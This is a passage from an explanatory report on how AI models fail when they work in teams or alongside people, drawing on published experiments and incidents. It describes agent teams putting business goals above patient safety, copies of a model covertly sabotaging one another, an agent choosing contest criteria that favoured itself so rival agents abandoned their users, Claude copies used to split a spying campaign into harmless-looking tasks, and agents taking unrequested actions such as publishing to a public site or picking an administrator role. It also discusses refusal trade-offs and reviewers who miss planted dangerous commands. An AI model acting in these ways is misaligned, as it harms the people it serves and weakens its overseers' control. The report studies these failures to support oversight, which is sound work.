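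Srinivasan and colleagues tested six ways of adding reviewers as a remedy. Each coder had a dedicated reviewer, the coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everyone. In each arrangement, the reviewers either had ordinary instructions or had to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six closed the gap in the sepsis task, and none was reliable in the news task. This fits the prediction that single-purpose checkers add little.

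Another part of the same prediction is that members with overlapping knowledge will do better, but the evidence for this is less favourable. In some teams, Srinivasan and colleagues told every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem it saw, whoever had caused it. This is fairly close to redundancy of functions, but it did not reliably help. The best results came from putting one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and giving the whole team a written safety specification. That looks more like appointing a good supervisor than forming a self-managing group. But the coders who shared responsibility did not necessarily know more about one another's work, so a team with overlapping knowledge might still do better.

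### What a newer model changed

Opus 4.5 came out three months after Opus 4.1, and Anthropic had tested it specifically for safety as an agent. To separate the effect of the newer model from the effect of teamwork, Shen and colleagues fitted an equation to the scores:

score = baseline + b₁ × team + b₂ × newer + b₃ × team × newer

Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a lone agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The first coefficient, b₁, is therefore the effect of teamwork on Opus 4.1, and b₂ is the difference between the two models when each works alone. The last coefficient, b₃, is an interaction like the one in the invented insurance office. It measures how much the effect of teamwork changes with the newer model, so the effect of teamwork on Opus 4.5 is b₁ + b₃. For ethics scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the results were:

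| Task | Teamwork with Opus 4.1 (b₁) | Newer model alone (b₂) | Interaction (b₃) | Teamwork with Opus 4.5 (b₁ + b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News | −0.142 | +0.213 | Not clearly different from 0 | About −0.142 |

In the consultancy, teams improved by 0.504 (the sum of b₂ and b₃), but lone models improved by only 0.066, so someone who tested only lone models would have concluded that little had changed. In the news task, the newer model improved by about the same amount alone and in teams, so the gap between them persisted. A team of Opus 4.5 still scored about 0.07 higher on that task than a lone Opus 4.1, so a newer team isn't necessarily worse than the older model it replaces, even when the gap persists.

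The average loss in the consultancy was small, but teams of Opus 4.5 sometimes produced proposals with very low ethics scores in the tasks about opening a car plant and influencing election sentiment.

Srinivasan and colleagues found no trend of the problem disappearing as models improve. The table lists how many points lower each model's teams scored on safety than the same model did alone. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models.

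| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Srinivasan and colleagues organised their teams differently. Opus 4.1 lost about 15 points on sepsis in the original experiment and 5 in this one. That difference is some evidence that the same model gets different results when its team is organised differently, although the researchers had changed other things too.

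### Other models and other kinds of group

Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between teams and lone agents in the OpenAI models they tested. GPT-4.1 scored so low alone that there was little room for a gap. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so a lone agent was frequently better at the business task as well. In a different experiment, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Delegated Misalignment* that letting GPT-5 delegate hazardous requests to a copy of itself raised the share carried out in full from 22% to 37%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, delegation lowered the share from 20% to 4%.

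Discussion can also make agents stricter. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), agents judged hard moral questions, such as whether an excuse was acceptable. Lone agents leaned towards "acceptable", while groups leaned towards "unacceptable". The groups were better at spotting bad excuses, but they also rejected some reasonable ones. Every agent in these groups considered the whole question, whereas the consultancy and software teams split a job into parts. The theory would predict this contrast, but the two kinds of task differ in too many other ways to prove the theory right.

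The definition of failure in the software tasks is also open to dispute. Shen and colleagues define misalignment as departing from what the aligned lone model does. In the sepsis task, a lone Opus 4.5 usually wrote a program that treated every patient, which is safe for people with sepsis but ignores the budget. A hospital with limited money might reasonably prefer a team's more selective program, provided it missed very few cases. A news service whose recommendations are 88% misinformation is much harder to defend.

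Dividing work among agents can only remove a safeguard that a lone model would have kept. When Shen and colleagues told agents to ignore ethics, a lone Opus 4.1 still wouldn't discharge sepsis patients in ways that endangered their lives, but teams were more willing to put the business goal first. In the news task, the same instructions worked on the lone model too, and its scores became similar to the teams'.

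### Agents with conflicting instructions

The agents in those experiments had a common goal, unlike those in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). There, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

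With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work, sometimes covertly. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, although in some runs one agent had first won by force. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting out the others, or never reached a settlement.

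The conflict is an extreme version of made work, since each agent pursued its own target and left the others with damage to repair. It fits the prediction about roles that meet their own measures, but the comparison with miners is loose. The groups on the Durham coal face could all have done their jobs well at the same time, while at most one of these agents could succeed. The agents also had nothing like the miners' solidarity to restrain them, and whoever gave them incompatible instructions had created the conflict.

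Even when the agents reached a truce, users did not always get what they wanted. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they held a performance contest between the three languages, and the losing agents abandoned their own users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust.

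### Work that depends on other agents' work

Anthropic had better results with a job that splits easily into parts. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266. Agents working separately found 21, but they processed about a quarter as much text and were told to search only the core of each project. Within those core areas, both methods cost roughly the same per flaw. The two methods found mostly different flaws, so the team added something.

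The agents had more trouble when they had to build on one another's work. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files extensively and completed most of their changes.

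All the games were bad, whichever model made them. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them as chief executive, made little difference, just as structure had little effect in the consultancy. The results also indirectly fit the prediction about passing on defects, because some agents avoided bad handovers by making almost none, and the games were still poor.

### Facts that nobody brings up

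A team can have every fact it needs and still choose wrongly. Psychologists study this with a "hidden profile", a task in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option, and facts known only to individual members point to the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of an evacuation. Every agent knows that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies ready. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents have to combine these two facts to see that the bridge is unsafe.

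Anthropic gave groups of four agents hidden-profile choices about hiring, investment and property, with 400 runs for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

Models from companies other than Anthropic have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on 65 such tasks. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with complete information averaged 80.7%. To find out which step was failing, they made every agent in some groups disclose all its facts in the first round. On a set of 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 4% to 93%, which shows that the agents could reason well from the facts once they were shared. In a smaller test on three tasks, telling the agents to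 share everything brought accuracy to only 47%.

People have the same difficulty, though perhaps less severely. On those three tasks, human groups chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 23% and 73%.

These results support only part of the prediction about dropped constraints. Every member of the group was responsible for the whole decision, so dividing the information was enough to cause the failures without dividing responsibility. The results also favour overlapping knowledge, since agents with all the facts did far better than agents who each had to ask for the missing ones. However, a poor choice of property doesn't breach a behaviour specification. The experiments show how a team might lose track of a register of people on ventilators, but not how often such a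 loss leads to harm.

### Copies that make the same choice

When 30 copies of one model started work on the fantasy game at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name. That mistake was harmless, but others in Anthropic's experiments were not. Agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity each decided to request a place in the queue about 30 times a second. An agent acting alone might have gained an advantage this way, but because they all did it, one run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

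People in the same position would probably have made more varied choices. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues found that language models in coordination games kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing, whereas human players chose differently from one another.

None of the six predictions covers this kind of failure. The Tavistock researchers studied crews of different men and had no reason to worry that all of them would have the same idea at once. But it matters for the prediction about checkers. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 defects out of 100. If their mistakes are independent, about 4 defects will get past both. If they miss exactly the same defects, all 20 will get through, because the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) cites evidence that language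 models' wrong answers are highly correlated.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than they did in its experiments, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. A company that builds a whole team of agents from one model and gives them nearly identical instructions will get little of that variety.

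## What goes wrong when people and a sound model share the work?

Adding people to a team brings in some of the variety that copies of one model lack. But people also leave things out, get tired and come to trust a tool that usually works. Information can go missing at each step as different people word the request, read the answer, approve it and act on it. In a large randomised study, members of the public who consulted a language model named a relevant illness roughly a third as often as the model did alone. In coding work, people approve nearly everything an agent asks to do, and in one experiment they caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. These results are weaker evidence for the theory's explanations, because few researchers compared different ways of organising the same work.

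In an invented example, a tenant phones a letting agency to report that the boiler keeps going out, and mentions having had headaches all week. The clerk asks an AI model how urgent it is to repair a boiler that keeps going out, but leaves out the headaches. The model replies that the most likely cause is low water pressure and that a visit within a week is reasonable. It adds that anyone in the flat who has headaches should turn the boiler off, go outside and call the gas emergency line, because the boiler might be producing carbon monoxide. A supervisor with 80 answers to approve that day reads only the first line before approving the answer. A scheduler copies "within a week" into the contractor's booking form, which has no space for the warning, and two nights later carbon monoxide poisons the tenant.

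The model gave a good answer to the question it received, and three people then had a chance to use the warning. The model could also have asked whether anyone in the flat felt unwell.

### What people leave out, and what they do with the answer

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what is lost when a person consults a model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illness at home, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best response, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

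The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario |
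|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. On average, then, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points before the model had named a relevant condition, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used the models.

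The earlier loss came partly from incomplete requests. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more symptoms later. This resembles the hidden-profile experiments with groups of agents, because the participant had the facts and the model had the medical knowledge.

The later loss had more to do with how participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions in each conversation, and 34% of those were on the doctors' lists. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33 conditions, and 39% of those were right, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

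The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave somebody in Britain an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the best course of action only 56.3% of the time. Participants chose it about 43% of the time with or without a model, so much of their failure on that question could be due to the models' errors. The results for naming conditions are better evidence of what is lost when people and models work together, because the models alone were nearly always right.

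Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now more than two years old and several generations behind. A newer model might recover some of the missing symptoms by asking better questions, but it would not necessarily help people choose between its suggestions. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether users would benefit.

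The participants were also only acting as patients. A person with real stomach pain knows where it hurts without looking it up, but may be too frightened to describe it clearly. When the researchers used GPT-4o to simulate the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Its results on each scenario were unrelated to those of the human participants. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would therefore have underestimated the problem and could not have told which scenarios people did worst on.

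### Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

A model can also suit a task but not the place where people do it. In an early example, Google tested a system in Thailand that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country had about 200 retina specialists for about 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

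*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses in 11 clinics used the system. Before they had it, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to an ophthalmologist, often in batches that covered several weeks. Results typically came back one or two weeks later. Most nurses could tell when an eye looked abnormal but not how serious the damage was, and some complained that doctors dismissed their opinions. One said, "They don't believe us." These nurses hoped the system would back them up.

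Google's system could give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject pictures too poor to judge. But nurses in the clinics photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean a long journey and lost wages. Nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected pictures, including some they thought showed healthy eyes. The system also had to upload every image, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours because the internet was slow.

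An accuracy figure can leave out patients whose pictures the system rejected. Suppose a system rejects the pictures of 200 out of 1,000 patients and is right about 95% of the other 800. Its developers could correctly report 95% accuracy, but only 760 of the 1,000 patients would get the right answer.

The model in Thailand does seem to have been accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease in a trial in the national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. A careful developer would also want the model to decline to judge an unclear picture. But Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, notes that an experienced clinician might know how to allow for poor lighting, while AI systems need training to do so.

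Google's team changed the process so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's medical record and decided whether the patient needed to travel. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary journeys and missed work, but gives no figures. The screening system also let nurses immediately refer patients with signs of disease, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own.

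The rejections resemble made work, because the system stayed accurate by leaving unclear cases to nurses, patients and specialists. This fits the prediction that roles meet their own measures and pass defects on, but it doesn't test the prediction, because nobody tried a different measure to see whether the burden on others fell. A human specialist might also have refused some of the same pictures. As with the order-entry software in Pittsburgh, each step had a sensible purpose and the trouble came from combining them. The Thai system was an image classifier with no behaviour specification, so it is only a rough precedent for language models. Later projects could learn from it, including a trial of a language model at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya.

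An unprepared organisation can also hold back a tool that works. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two tools in a large public education system. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs, and the other screens recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. The developers of the photographic tool had an early model within two months but needed more than six further months to arrange data collection in additional schools. Internal reviewers of the reading tool insisted on conditions such as limits on who could see a child's risk score and a formal route for referring children to qualified staff.

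The delays probably did some good, since a risk score does little to help a child if nobody qualified can act on it. Legara and colleagues warn that human review can otherwise become "nominal". They base this on experience and earlier research, and did not measure how often it happens.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Decades ago, engineers were creating jobs like the letting agency supervisor's in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

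Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output smoothly, while a novice tends to overshoot in both directions. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour early to find this out, whereas someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information. People also usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

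Watching is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The operator may also be unable to tell whether the machine is right. A company often installs a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to decide which of the machine's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training, since their operators have the fewest chances to learn from problems.

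Applying this to AI models is an inference, and some parts transfer better than others. Unlike someone watching a dial, the supervisor at the letting agency could have reread the answer, asked the model for its reasons or phoned the tenant. Checking is also sometimes much easier than doing. A reviewer can run a program that they could not have written, for example. But dangerous answers are still rare among harmless ones, and a person who only approves assessments gets little practice at making them.

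### How often people approve what an agent wants to do

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before actions such as running a command on the user's computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Users could approve 97% of commands without being careless, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% were harmless. They also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do not approve everything. A plan concerns a task the user understands and cares about, though a user may reject one simply because they prefer another approach.

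Anthropic's experiment is more informative because it had a known right answer. An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default for many users, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the automated check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

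Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Bainbridge's argument would predict such a decline, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. None of them had their own code at risk, which probably made them less careful than an employee working on a live database. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product. But even if real employees were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

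Experienced users give an agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* also reports that they interrupt more often during complex tasks. This is evidence that they are not simply neglecting oversight, but we would need to know whether they interrupt at the right moments.

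These results give little support to the prediction that overseers spend their time on emergencies. The deputies in Durham spent so much time on emergencies that they had none left for prevention. By contrast, a developer who uses Claude Code in manual mode may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, nearly all harmless, and the rare emergency gets too little attention.

The prediction may fit better at a later stage, when colleagues review the code. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use the automated check deliver about 25% more code changes. If their colleagues had no extra time for reviewing, each change would get a fifth less review time. But Anthropic did not report how those colleagues divided their time between urgent problems and preventing new ones, so the prediction remains largely untested here.

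### Whether reviewers become less critical

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who check changes to shared code before a project accepts them. Each had reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. To see how reviewers changed with experience, Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into ten stages, from earliest to latest.

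| | Earliest stage | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of such comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents' code may have improved. All four main agents received updates during those months. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, and that the code changes did not get smaller. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

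This rules out reviewers having become more lenient towards everyone, but the agents could still have started writing better code, which would also have raised approval of their work without changing approval of human work. Experience and date are hard to separate too, since both increase with every review a person writes.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the likelier explanation because comments declined as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would have approved more changes but inspected them just as closely. This is not a strong argument, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write about. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. That may reflect a growing backlog, but it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

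The theory predicts that people inside a deployment come to see its poor performance as normal. Experienced reviewers flagged fewer faults than newcomers. Equal numbers would have counted against the prediction, but the result supports it only weakly, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find. Anthropic's experiment avoids that problem because the planted command was equally dangerous whenever it appeared. However, the decline in that experiment happened within a single session and may have been ordinary fatigue. The colliery managers in Durham had a settled belief that their troubled seam was normal, but neither group of researchers asked reviewers what they believed about the agents' error rate.

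### Serious harm in sessions with human approval

Anthropic also found real coding sessions in which human approval failed to prevent serious harm. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session involved and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, and 2.4% of those with the automated check, the agent did something the user had not explicitly requested that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database.

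The model was clearly at fault in these sessions. Anthropic gives examples of such errors from its own offices, where the automated check stopped them. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. When asked to set up read-only access to billing information, it chose a role with full administrative control. A model working alone could make these mistakes, so they are not deployment-level failures. The organisational failure in the flagged sessions was that the person responsible for stopping the model's mistake did not stop it.

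In some cases the person may never have seen the command. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered tools that can run almost any program. A user with such a rule is still officially in manual mode, but much of the review does not happen. Anthropic does not report how many of the harmful sessions involved rules like these.

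The gap between 6.3% and 2.4% is not a fair measure of how much worse human approval is, because users chose which mode to work in and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The flagged sessions were also unusual, so we cannot conclude that 6.3% of all manually approved sessions cause serious harm.

### Doctors who lose their AI assistance

Bainbridge's claim about fading skills has some support from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors' unaided performance changed after their hospitals began using AI in colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The AI helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

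The Decoder reports that the researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced AI and some after its use had become routine. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the plausible range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the patients were otherwise alike, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have found.

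The study was observational, so the patients being compared may have differed. Doctors might have used the AI for only some kinds of patient, or something else might have changed in the clinics at the same time. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They also told *GI & Hepatology News*, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Romańczyk suspected overreliance on AI was part of the cause, but the study did not measure the doctors' attention.

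If the drop was real, a mistake by the AI did not cause it, because the doctors did these examinations without AI. A hospital that checked its doctors' results only when they had AI assistance would not notice the drop until the AI broke down. Doctors who train with AI from the start could be worse off. Bainbridge worried that operators of automated plants relied on skills from earlier manual work that the next generation would never acquire.

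None of the six predictions covers this kind of failure. Trist expected self-managing groups to become more capable as they took on more decisions. The endoscopists kept responsibility for the whole examination but handed over part of the visual search, and they may have become less capable as a result.

### When somebody acts on the answer

At the letting agency, the warning reached the scheduler but was lost because the booking form had no place for it. Acting on a model's answer can also change the information the model receives next. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI systems fail without human-machine collaboration* describes predictive policing systems that used past crime records to forecast where crimes would occur. Officers went to the predicted areas and crime there fell. The lower figures reduced the forecasts for those areas, so the police moved elsewhere and crime rose again. The developers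 did not understand how officers used the forecasts, and the officers did not realise that their patrols were altering the data.

This account includes no named city or figures, so it shows how such a cycle could work but not how common it is. The model is also questionable, since a better one might have accounted for where the police had been. But the developers would have needed to know about the patrols to build it, and the officers had that information.

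In research summarised by UNSW BusinessThink, Sharon Parker and colleagues have extended sociotechnical theory to cover people and technology that keep changing in response to each other. The original idea of joint optimisation can sound like a one-time design task. An agency might test its model and its supervisor together in January, but by June it might have a newer model and a supervisor who has approved thousands of answers without finding anything wrong.

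## Which of these failures could a better-aligned model prevent?

A sceptic could say that the electricity company's failure was a model failure. A truly well-aligned programmer would have realised that a disconnection list needs some protection for vulnerable customers, asked whether the company kept a register of them, and refused to deliver the program without an answer. The man on the ventilator would then have kept his power, however badly the company had divided the work.

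This objection is right about some failures. Training can remove failures in which a model ignores facts it has, and reduce those in which it could have asked for a missing fact. But training can't give anyone the authority to answer the model's questions, or settle which of two managers an agent should obey. The sceptic also uses "well-aligned" to mean more than following a specification when tested alone.

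### Three permissible decisions that discriminate

In an invented example, a lender's branches offer a standard loan at 6% a year. The lender also wants to sell a quick loan that customers can apply for by phone, and it gives the campaign to three copies of a well-aligned model. One copy picks districts with few bank branches, because people there have the most use for a phone loan. Another sets the price at 9%, which most customers accepted in a trial. The third writes an honest advert that states the price clearly.

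Most people in the chosen districts belong to an ethnic minority. Suppose that 80% of the lender's minority borrowers live there, compared with 20% of its other borrowers, and that both groups repay equally well. If everyone in those districts takes the quick loan and everyone elsewhere takes the standard one, minority borrowers pay 8.4% interest on average and the others pay 6.6%. On a loan of £10,000, the difference is £180 a year.

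No agent used anyone's ethnicity, and each decision looks reasonable by itself. The agent that picked the districts didn't have the price. The agent that set the price had information about the cheaper loan but not about where the campaign would run. The advert writer had the districts and the price, but no information about the cheaper loan. Lenders have a long history of treating minority districts differently, so a better model in any of these roles might still have identified a possible problem. The advert writer could have sent a query about who lived in these districts and whether they would qualify for a cheaper loan, though its usefulness would have depended on who received it.

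### Four kinds of failure

Small changes to the example produce four different failures, which need different remedies.

| Failure | How it could happen at the lender | What training can do | What the lender has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong priority | The advert writer knows about the cheaper loan and who lives in the districts, but carries on because its ticket asks for applications | Remove it | Stop rewarding applications alone |
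| Missing fact | The advert writer doesn't know about the cheaper loan and doesn't ask | Reduce it | Put the fact on the ticket, or make it easy to ask |
| Unanswered question | The advert writer asks, but the campaign manager is responsible only for the quick loan and ignores the question | Make the agent stop instead of guessing | Give somebody the duty and authority to answer |
| Conflicting instructions | One manager bans the use of data on ethnicity, and another demands proof that prices are fair to every ethnic group | Help the agent to notice and report the conflict | Decide which instruction applies |

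The sceptic's case is strongest when the failure is a wrong priority, because the agent has everything it needs and a developer can train it to choose differently. The improvement in consultancy teams between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 suggests that training could in principle remove much of this kind of failure. However, the gap persisted in the news task, and no current model passes every test of its specification.

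Training can also teach a model to ask about missing facts, but answering its questions takes somebody's time. Suppose the lender's agents handle 1,000 tickets a month, five of which leave out something serious. If the agents ask about 80% of the serious omissions and 10% of the harmless tickets, they send about 104 questions, of which four matter. At ten minutes each, the answers take more than 17 hours a month. Whoever writes them may soon stop reading the questions carefully, as the people approving an agent's commands did. A better model would ask fewer pointless questions, but it can't identify which omissions matter without some information about what is missing.

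Asking what a task is for also helps only if the answer is honest. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then had other copies of Claude carry them out. A copy that asked about its task would probably have received a lie. The copy that split up the campaign may have been in a better position to refuse.

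When nobody answers, a model can still refuse to continue. Refusing would have prevented the harm at the lender, and a visible stoppage is much better than a hidden injustice. But a model that stopped at every unanswered question would also delay a lot of harmless work, and the lender might tell it to carry on, or replace it. In the consultancy experiments, the other agents soon stopped sending messages to those that refused. A refusal therefore protects customers only if the organisation treats it as a reason to find somebody who can decide.

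Conflicting instructions are easier to handle when one source clearly outranks the other. OpenAI's specification ranks a business above its users, but it doesn't rank two managers in the same business. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how autonomous agents fail, describes such conflicts as partly a governance matter, because somebody has to choose whose interests come first. At the lender, a separate team could check prices against data on ethnicity that the marketing agents never see. That would satisfy both managers, but an advert writer has no power to set one up.

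Wrong priorities, missing facts and conflicting instructions roughly match LaCroix's three sources of misalignment, and improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others. The unanswered question fits these sources less well, because the agent may have the right objective and know exactly what it lacks.

These failures can overlap. If any competent loan adviser would have asked about cheaper loans, an agent that didn't ask might have had the wrong priority as well as a missing fact. The lender could test this by rerunning the job with the fact on the ticket. If the agent still wrote the same advert, missing information wasn't the main problem.

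Some failures happen after the model has given its answer. The model at the letting agency gave the right warning about carbon monoxide, but the booking form had no space for it. A better model couldn't have added a space to the form, but it might have put the warning in the first line of its answer, where the supervisor would have seen it.

### Does alignment carry over from parts to wholes?

Großmann makes a more general argument against relying on better models. A developer's tests of one model can show that companies can deploy it safely only if the model still behaves well when it interacts with other well-behaved models. If companies have to test the group separately, the developer's tests were not enough. The same problem returns when the group starts dealing with customers, institutions and competitors, so someone has to establish alignment again at each level.

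Großmann cites several experiments besides the one by Shen and colleagues. De Marzo and colleagues gave agents a default opinion and found that pressure to conform could push a whole population to the opposite opinion. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and let them talk privately. The agents sometimes pursued conflicting goals and did worse as a group, although agents that talked about colluding didn't always do it. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents spoke could change the group's decision, even when the models and prompts stayed the same.

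The sceptic could reply that these experiments show only that flawed agents combine badly. Großmann concedes that the studies use different notions of alignment, and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so the claim that perfectly aligned agents can form a harmful group goes beyond the evidence. The sceptic's claim that such agents would form a good group has no experimental support either, because nobody has perfectly aligned agents to test.

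Much of the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned agent is one that behaves well in every possible group, alignment carries over to groups by definition, but a developer can't establish it by testing the agent alone. If an aligned agent is only one that behaves well on its own, a developer can test for that, but the result doesn't guarantee that groups will behave well. Großmann's argument is a convincing warning against treating tests of single agents as tests of groups. It doesn't establish how often groups go wrong, and Opus 4.5's results in the consultancy suggest that good behaviour sometimes carries over fairly well.

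### Two agents that would each accept an off switch

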